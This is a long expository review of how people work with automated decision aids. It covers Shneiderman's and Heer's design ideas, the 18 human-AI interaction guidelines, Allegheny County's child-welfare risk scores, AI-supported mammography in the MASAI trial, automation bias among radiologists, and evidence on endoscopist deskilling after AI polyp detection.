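One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera, which sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while the user chooses what to photograph and previews the picture before taking it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, she can touch the person's face on the screen. Shneiderman had reason to value that feature because, at one of the 1997 debates, a colleague had taken pictures with his autofocus camera without knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. It focused on a poster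 behind the speakers, and almost all the photographs were unusable.

He also compared four ways to give pain relief after surgery:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents overdoses | The patient squeezes the trigger, and the machine uses sensor data to choose a safe dose |
| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The machine chooses each dose without the patient |

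Shneiderman preferred the design that combined high automation with high human control, in which hospital staff monitor hundreds of the devices from a control centre. He allowed exceptions for airbags, which have to inflate before anyone could approve it, and for playing the piano, which a learner wants to do herself. Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019) makes a related point about robot musicians, that asking whether a machine will take over a task can obscure the question of what that would mean.

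Shneiderman's two axes help counter the assumption that more automation always means less user control, but they don't show which decisions the person and the machine each control. In his preferred pain-relief device, the patient chooses when to ask for a dose and the machine sets the amount, even if she wants more. That may well be the right design, but calling her control "high" hides this limit. The four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, which separate analysing from deciding and acting, describe the arrangement more exactly. Shneiderman said that the field still needed objective measures of control and autonomy, and he left deskilling and fading vigilance as open problems.

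In *Agency plus Automation*, Heer (2019) proposed a more specific way to combine the two, based on systems he had helped build for cleaning and exploring data and for translating. His main idea was a shared representation of the task. Matuschak's notes on the paper explain this as a set of actions that either the person or the machine can propose, the person can adapt, and the machine can interpret. In the translation system, Predictive Translation Memory, the shared representation was the sentence that the translator and the program completed together.

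A suggestion of this kind adds a fourth choice to Horvitz's three. It interrupts less than a question and commits the user to less than an action, so a program can offer one even when the probability that the user wants it is fairly low. But TransType's users became slower, partly because they had to read so many suggestions. Heer's slides for a 2018 talk, *Agency + Automation*, list a loss of critical engagement and expertise among the problems of automation, and bias, mistakes and the lack of an overall view among the problems of leaving control to the user.

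### Eighteen guidelines

By 2019, designers had so much advice about AI that much of it was hard to find. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) reduced it to 18 rules. Eight of them correspond to principles in the 1999 paper by Horvitz, who also co-wrote the guidelines.

The team collected 168 recommendations from industry, the press and research papers, and grouped them into 35 ideas. They dropped ideas that were too vague (such as "build trust"), too narrow or not specific to AI, which left 20. Eleven team members then looked for examples of these 20 in 13 products and features, and merged, split and removed guidelines until they had 18.

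For the main test, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 people with experience in interface design or research. Each examined one feature of a familiar product, such as a navigation app's route planning, and looked for cases where it followed or broke each guideline. Across 20 products, they reported 313 cases of following a guideline and 277 of breaking one. They also gave 89 neutral ratings and 106 ratings of "does not apply". The team reworded nine unclear guidelines, and another 11 experts preferred the new wording for all but one.

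Three of the guidelines show how the advice worked in real products:

- Make clear how well the system can do what it can do. A music service introduced its recommendations with "we think you'll like", which told listeners that it was guessing.
- Support efficient correction. A voice assistant displayed each new reminder with a note that the user could tap to edit it.
- Scope services when in doubt. A phone keyboard offered three or four words instead of inserting one.

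Products often broke the guideline that a system should make clear why it did what it did. One navigation app labelled its route "best" without giving any criteria, while another at least indicated that its route was the fastest.

The test showed that designers could understand the guidelines and find examples of them in many products. It did not measure whether people made better decisions with products that followed the guidelines. Most participants worked at the same large software company, although 11 were interns from various universities.

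Amershi and colleagues left out Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainty, because an evaluator cannot see that calculation on a screen. They also merged "fallback to a human where appropriate" into the guideline on scoping services, after finding few examples of it. A designer could therefore follow all 18 guidelines and still build a program with the wrong threshold for acting. Amershi and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested that designers and model developers work on such choices together, for instance by having the program show several options until its model is accurate enough to act for the user.

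*Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines* (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023) found another gap in a similar guidebook from Google. Practitioners used the guidebook to solve design problems, teach colleagues and communicate across teams, but they wanted more help at the start of a project, when a team decides what problem to solve and whether AI suits it. Guidelines for correcting bad suggestions apply only after a team has decided that the product should make suggestions.

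The 2019 rules are even harder to apply to generative AI. The products in the test recommended, sorted, searched or predicted, and the closest to a writing tool was the phone keyboard. A keyboard user can compare four words at a glance, but comparing four drafts of a report could take an hour. Making clear what a system can do is also harder when people can ask it for almost anything. Voice assistants already had this problem in 2019. One participant complained that the assistant didn't indicate what she could ask for, and evaluators marked more guidelines as not applicable to voice assistants than to any other kind of product.

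## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person is more likely than the program to be right about it, and researchers can rarely check this on real decisions. They could at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff have used computer-generated risk scores since August 2016, because a software fault made some of the scores wrong in the first year.

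### From the phone call to the decision

A teacher, a relative or anyone else worried about a child can call the hotline. If the report alleges physical or sexual abuse, the county must investigate. About four-fifths of reports concern matters such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and for these the county can choose whether to investigate. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's records and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. The office makes more than 80 such decisions a day, according to a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

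The county's databases hold far more about some families than a screener has time to read. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses hundreds of these facts, including earlier reports and criminal and behavioural health records, into a score from 1 to 20. Its first version used two statistical models: one predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and the other predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

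Suppose a report concerns two brothers. The older scores 11 for risk of foster care and 19 for risk of another report, and the younger scores 9 and 14. The screener sees 19, but not which child or prediction it belongs to. If either boy had scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen would also have shown the label "mandatory screen-in", and the supervisor would have had to use an override process to decline an investigation. With these scores no label appears, although 19 is nearly the top of the scale.

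The county later dropped the model that predicted new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. The score now estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. It predicts what officials and courts will do, although the county's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as the likelihood of harm. Officials and courts may miss a child who is in danger, or remove one who is not.

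By 2024, the display had also changed. If a household had a child under 16 and scored 18 to 20, the software showed "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and selected an investigation by default. If every child was at least seven and the score was 1 to 12, it showed "low-risk protocol" and the default was not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family does not see the score.

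Two papers by overlapping teams who studied the same office differ on when the screener sees the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who made their recommendation before running the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners who used the score to form their recommendation. A screener who has already made a recommendation can compare the score with her own judgement. In both accounts, the supervisor sees the score from the start.

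### When the scores were wrong

The fault was in the tool's database queries, which sometimes returned a zero where a family had a record. The model could therefore score a family with a long history as if its history were short. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown on screen with recalculated scores for the same reports. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

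The researchers used reports from January 2015 to July 2016, before the county began using the tool, and from August 2016 to December 2017. They excluded reports without a score, reports that the law required the county to investigate, and reports on families already under investigation. That left 11,802 reports, with 27,575 records of individual children.

If staff had simply followed the screen, they would have investigated reports with the same displayed score at the same rate, whatever the recalculated score. They did not:

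| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score 11–15, which was too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11–15, which was right or too high | About 30% |
| Displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |

Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They investigated more than half of the families that the tool had mistakenly labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted inflated scores.

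The investigators' findings support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 per cent of the rest.

Staff would have produced much the same pattern if they had ignored the tool and decided from the call and the records alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore needed to show that the tool had changed decisions. After it was introduced, staff still investigated about 45 per cent of reports overall, but they investigated more of the high-scoring reports and fewer of the low-scoring ones. Among reports whose recalculated scores qualified them for the mandatory label, the share investigated rose from 58 per cent before the tool was introduced to 71 per cent afterwards.

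Among the reports that deserved the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made no difference to these reports, it is unclear why the investigation rate rose when the county introduced the tool. Staff may have learned from the tool which kinds of history to take seriously, or there may have been too few badly wrong scores to show an effect.

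Recalculating the score corrects the calculation, but a family with a correct score of 19 may still be perfectly safe. Some recalculated scores also reflected later information, such as a change in who the county thought had harmed the child. The comparison shows that staff could often compensate for faulty inputs, but it can't show how often their final decisions were right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought access to the original records was a key reason for the result. A screener who opened the database could see the history that the faulty query had missed. She had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the tool gave her only a number, without reasons. A list of the facts behind the score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have looked so complete that she stopped opening the records.

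### What screeners knew, and what they didn't

Kawakami and colleagues visited the office twice to see how screeners worked with the tool, spending about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half.

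Screeners relied on details that the model lacked. They used the allegation to work out what had probably happened in the home, and used that to decide how much weight to give the score. They also treated old records differently than the model did. A GroupLens (2022) blog post about the study by Cheng and colleagues describes a worker who looked through the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse. For her purposes, a prison term ten years earlier had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

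Although the county had provided training, screeners did not know which facts went into the tool's score or how much each one counted. Some changed the data slightly and ran the tool again to see what would happen, and one asked a researcher to explain it. Their theories about how it worked were sometimes wrong. A screener who wrongly believes that the score ignores a parent's criminal record may count that record twice.

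Some screeners felt pressure to agree with the score, or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. They also thought managers discounted their feedback about the tool. The county's review reports these complaints, yet concludes that the tool has not overridden human participation. The complaints and the conclusion can both be true, since staff did override many scores. But the number of overrides doesn't measure how often a screener had doubts and let the score stand.

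Staff elsewhere may give scores little weight. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but rarely changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said it relied too heavily on the past and lacked context. That criticism may be sound in some cases and an excuse in others, and judging which requires information about the particular family.

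### The dispute over racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the county had relied on the tool alone, assuming it would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points in the decisions staff actually made with the tool.

The county then sent the researchers a corrected dataset, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, ran everything again. The first three rows below are their results, and the last follows from their counts of children with the mandatory label:

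| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory label only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding still holds, but its size depends on the hypothetical rule for deciding whom to investigate. A tool that investigated everyone scoring 15 or more would have investigated 58 per cent of all the children, well above the share staff investigated. A stricter rule narrows the gap, though it is still wider than the staff's. The table also shows that staff had almost the same gap before they had the tool. Staff therefore prevented the added disparity that full automation would have introduced, but left their existing disparity largely unchanged.

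In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children, and staff using the tool were right for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the tool and 50.4 per cent for staff, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They also doubted the measure itself, because it counts removals from home, and an investigation can itself lead to a removal. They added that it was unfair to judge staff by this measure, since staff were not trying to predict removals.

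The county takes a different view of the tool's effect on racial disparities, and emphasises studies that compare decisions before and after it adopted the tool. Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced gaps between Black and white children in investigations and removals. According to the county's review, a 2023 draft of that study found that the investigation gap among the highest-risk reports fell by 83 per cent, from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The draft compared the change with trends among reports that the tool did not affect, which helps to rule out other causes.

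These results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues. A tool can produce a wide racial gap when its scores alone determine decisions, yet narrow the gap when people use it as one piece of evidence. The size of the improvement is less certain. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the tool did not significantly change disparities, and Stapleton and colleagues' figures show a fall of less than a point across all discretionary reports.

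The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), calls the 2023 draft independent, but two of the draft's three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that won the contract to develop the tool. The summary also reports that Stanford evaluators commissioned by the county found that the racial gap in removals had disappeared. It marks neither that result nor the 32 per cent reduction they found in the investigation gap as statistically significant.

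*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides better evidence from a field experiment in a Colorado county with a similar tool. Workers' access to the score reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Equal rates would not by themselves prove that decisions were fair, because the needs of two groups of children can differ and families can experience an investigation as help or harm.

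### Why lay people did worse

In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published experiments with much less encouraging results. For *Disparate Interactions*, they recruited people online to read short profiles of criminal defendants and predict whether each would break the terms of pretrial release. People who saw a risk score predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the score alone. Seeing the score also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

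In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen added loan applications and tried several ways of presenting the score. With every presentation, participants were poor judges of the score's accuracy and their own. They did not rely on the score more when it performed better.

| | Allegheny staff | Green and Chen's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The call, the county's records and the score | A short profile, mostly of facts the score already used |
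| Expertise | Paid screeners, many trained before the tool | Members of the public |
| Time | About six minutes a decision for the supervisors observed, after the screener's work | A series of profiles in one online session |
| Accountability | A real family, a supervisor and a record of the decision | A small payment for accurate predictions |
| Test of success | Did decisions follow the recalculated score? | Did predictions match what happened? |

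The most direct explanation is that the two groups had different information. An override improves on a score only if the person knows something relevant that is missing from the score or wrong in it. A screener could find the missing record in the database or hear about a new danger from the caller. Green and Chen's participants had little information beyond the facts the model had already used, so when they departed from the score they were mostly weighing the same facts less well. The county's review cites a trial in Colorado in which staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources.

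Expertise and accountability can't be the whole explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges who saw risk scores had both. They overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and the racial gap grew. Accountability may also push a screener towards the score. If she overrides a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, her decision is on file, while an unnecessary investigation is less likely to be traced to her.

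The last row of the table may matter most. The Allegheny study tested whether staff could compensate for bad data, which can be checked against a record. Green and Chen asked people to improve on a forecast, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date next month, which nobody can look up. Allegheny staff have not clearly shown that they can improve on a forecast either, because the accuracy comparison reversed.

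No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time. Researchers could give trained screeners old reports with planted errors in the scores and let only half of the screeners open the records. They could repeat the test with screeners who joined after 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people who had always worked with a score would check it as well as their predecessors did, and that question now applies to far more of the staff.

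### Reviews and legal challenges

On its public page, the county still describes the tool as a support for screeners and supervisors. The Stanford evaluators' second study compared about 31,000 children from before the county adopted the tool with about 20,000 from October 2019 to March 2021. The county became less likely to investigate low-scoring reports and much more likely to investigate high-scoring ones. The share of investigated children whose families had a case opened fell by 20 per cent, but it also fell by 18 per cent among reports of abuse, where staff do not use the score. Other policy changes therefore probably explain most of the fall. The later period also included the first year of the pandemic.

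An ethical review that the county commissioned judged the tool appropriate, largely because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The county's review describes discussions with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, who mostly opposed such tools. They feared more surveillance and racial bias, and some would rather have given the money to families. The county replied that these concerns did not appear justified and noted that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps, but that evidence is not about surveillance.

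Legal challenges have centred on disabled parents. Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have intellectual disabilities, sued the county and six of its employees in 2024 after losing custody of their baby. WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF* reports that a judge refused to dismiss the case, but the article does not mention the screening tool. According to *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy group's attack on screening scores, a federal inquiry into whether the tool discriminates against disabled people has been open since 2022 without public findings.

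In its 2024 review, the county promised new screeners a training module on how the tool works and feedback on which of their overrides had improved decisions. It was also considering replacing the single score with several scores for different outcomes. Its remaining work included measuring the tool's effect on child safety.

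## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Allegheny's screeners rarely find out whether a risk score was right about a family. Doctors who look for cancer get more reliable feedback, because a laboratory can test the tissue they remove and many missed cancers are found later. Researchers can therefore measure how working with AI changes a doctor's detection.

Researchers have tested AI in two different roles in breast screening and colonoscopy. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. In colonoscopy, a doctor (the endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera while software draws a box on the live picture around anything that may be a polyp. The endoscopist has to notice a polyp while the camera is passing it, whereas a radiologist can reopen a mammogram as often as she likes.

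### The MASAI trial

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, so that one may catch what the other misses. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week and no sign of cancer in most of them. Programmes are also short of radiologists. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could replace some second readings without more cancers being missed.

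Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, in equal proportions, to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. They recruited the women at four sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The software gave each mammogram in the AI group a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial was based.

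Double reading 100 mammograms takes 200 readings. AI-supported reading reduced that by 44 per cent, to about 112, so roughly one woman in eight had a second reader.

The researchers published their results in three stages, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, brings together in a review of AI and clinical reasoning:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
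| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for more tests, first 80,033 women | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, first 80,033 women | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The fourth row shows the trial's main measure, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. The readers may have missed such a cancer, or it may have grown quickly after the screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) set out to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. That meets the target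 but does not establish a reduction, despite AusDoc's headline. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively.

Sensitivity, in the last row, is the first row divided by the sum of the first and fourth, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), which is about 80.5 per cent. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to about 78 per cent, so most of the improvement comes from finding more cancers. Some of those extra cancers may have been growing too slowly ever to harm the woman. The trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

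In a large randomised trial, radiologists using AI did far fewer readings, found more cancers and raised no more false alarms. This is strong evidence for the arrangement as a whole. It is little evidence of how carefully any one radiologist looked, because the AI group differed from the other in several ways at once, including the number of readers, the marks on the images and what a reader could infer about the score. For example, a radiologist reading alone knew that the software had not put the mammogram in its highest risk group.

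Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the software marks 85 of the cancers. Radiologists working without AI would have found 8 of the other 15. With AI, they find 77 of the marked cancers but only 3 of the unmarked ones, because they search less hard where there is no mark. The programme catches 80 cancers, the same total as if they had found 72 of the marked cancers and all 8 of the others. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look separately at the cancers the software missed.

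### Readers and wrong suggestions

Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without AI and 39 per cent with it, according to Sánchez. This is direct evidence that the absence of an AI mark can make readers less vigilant. However, the test was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a screening clinic.

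The same readers were better at dismissing false alarms with AI, correctly clearing a median of 39 per cent of those cases, compared with 21 per cent without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The researchers attributed this to readers looking at the false prompts more quickly and superficially.

AI can also direct attention well. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, and distinguished the cancers from the other cases more accurately with AI. The Radiological Society of North America reports that the 12 readers also spent more time on the areas that contained real lesions. Focusing on marked areas helps a reader when the marks are right, but makes her more likely to miss a cancer elsewhere.

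Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested what radiologists do when the software actively suggests a wrong answer. They asked 27 radiologists to place 50 mammograms in the categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

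| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three experience groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see little benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was right more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still less than half the time.

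These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so part of each gap may come from correct suggestions helping readers. Also, no patient depended on the answers. Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far more than clinical systems make. This error rate limits what the experiment can show about how much harm automation bias does in practice, but readers wouldn't necessarily be more careful with a better system, because they would see fewer errors and have less reason to doubt it.

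Evidence from ordinary hospital work suggests that doctors come to agree with AI more often over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs, over more than 100,000 scans. The radiologists rejected 30 per cent of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all of them.

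During the same rollout, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have had less time to question them. Agreement rates cannot distinguish these explanations, because radiologists would agree with the flags more often in either case. Mortality is also an insensitive measure of reading errors, since most patients would survive a missed finding or a false alarm.

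### Why AI predictions did not help the average radiologist

A radiologist can also make worse judgments by giving a good AI prediction too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from old chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologist saw an AI prediction and whether she saw the patient's clinical history. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses the data and reports 324 cases and 227 radiologists. In one part of the experiment, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four conditions.

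The clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI predictions did not. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues traced the missed gains to two errors in how the radiologists combined the predictions with their own judgement. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, and they ignored the overlap between the two.

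An invented case shows how each error works. Suppose 10 in 100 patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31 per cent. She then sees that the AI also predicts disease.

| What the AI's prediction rests on | Correct probability | Her mistake | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate sign, which should multiply the odds by four again | 64% | She only doubles the odds | 47% |
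| The same shadow she has already seen | 31% | She multiplies the odds by four again | 64% |

In the first row she trusts the AI too little, and in the second she counts the same shadow twice. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first estimate but could make the second worse. She would need to know what the prediction is based on, and she can't learn that from a probability alone.

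Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should usually give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. The AI would decide the cases it handles well alone, which saves radiologists time. Radiologists would read the rest without seeing the AI's predictions, so unhelpful predictions couldn't influence them. This is the deferral rule from Horvitz's line of work, with an added reason to withhold the AI's prediction on cases it passes to a radiologist.

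Because no person looks at the first group, a software fault like the one in Allegheny could affect every case in it until somebody checked a sample. The experiment also measured radiologists reading old cases with an unfamiliar tool. They may use it differently with experience, since the lung-clot study shows that doctors' habits can change a great deal in two years.

Differences in design may explain why the results of Agarwal and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Dratsch and colleagues, whose radiologists followed the machine too readily. Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists probabilities from a real system, while Dratsch and colleagues showed them a ready-made category after the machine had given ten correct answers in a row. Some radiologists may also give too little weight to a machine's output when they have a firm view of their own and too much when they have none.

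The MASAI trial followed only part of the advice. The software's score determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but a radiologist still read every one and saw the software's marks. The trial does not show whether the programme would have done better or worse with the marks hidden.

### Flagging polyps during a colonoscopy

Endoscopists look mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and remove them on the spot. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

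AI that flags possible polyps during colonoscopy has raised the adenoma detection rate in many trials. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which the rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. In routine care, a comparison of about 334,000 colonoscopies, which included control sites, found that the odds of finding an adenoma were 22 per cent higher where the software was available (the limbic, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*).

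AI helps less, or not at all, when doctors already find many polyps. *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomised trial with very experienced endoscopists, found no added benefit. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, another randomised trial, found more adenomas per patient with AI, mostly tiny ones, but no significant rise in the share of patients with at least one adenoma detected. Doctors also remove 11 to 39 per cent more harmless polyps when they use the software, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces colorectal cancer cases or deaths.

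The software can flag only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to clean the bowel wall, look behind its folds and withdraw the camera slowly enough. If she takes less care with these steps because the software has flagged nothing, it cannot make up for what she misses.

### Unaided detection in four Polish centres

Budzyń and colleagues examined how endoscopists performed without AI once they had begun using it on other days. Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the date of a patient's colonoscopy determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the introduction with those without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after the introduction, while doctors got used to the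 software.

The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, and most of the doctors' individual rates fell.

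On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, which was no improvement on the doctors' earlier unaided work. It appears to be a gain of 2.9 points only when compared with days without AI in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in this way, because their control groups consisted of doctors who used AI on other days.

The study was observational, though, and much else changed that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Doctors may have hurried under the heavier workload, and the researchers had no record of how long they took to withdraw the camera. The later group was also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and included more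 men, which would raise it.

Rates fell most at the centres where they had started high, which could mean that those starting rates were unusually high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per colonoscopy did not change. The doctors also knew whether the software was on.

If the fall was real, three months seems too short for people with decades of practice to forget how to recognise a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box around a polyp could search less widely the next day without it. This would be a change of habit, perhaps easier to reverse than the loss of skill through disuse that Bainbridge described in operators.

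### Replies and later evidence

Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, in a comment quoted in Hospital + Healthcare's *Does routine AI assistance erode endoscopy skills?* Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) disputed what the study meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, they argued that doctors naturally practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention elsewhere. For example, an endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They thought this shift became unsafe only if hospitals failed to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or wrong.

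The Polish results offer little support for the benign version of this account. If the doctors had been exposing more of the bowel wall, some of that benefit should have carried over to the days without AI, but they found fewer adenomas on those days. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried more about trainees, who might never develop the search patterns of a good endoscopist. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was a source of hypotheses and that new trials had to determine whether the effect was real.

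A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They counted colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. This measure is quicker to record than adenoma detection because it needs no laboratory test.

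| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more with AI. Their later rate of 36.3 per cent is weak evidence of lasting improvement, because their patients were older in that phase and almost all of the difference disappeared after adjustment. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed.

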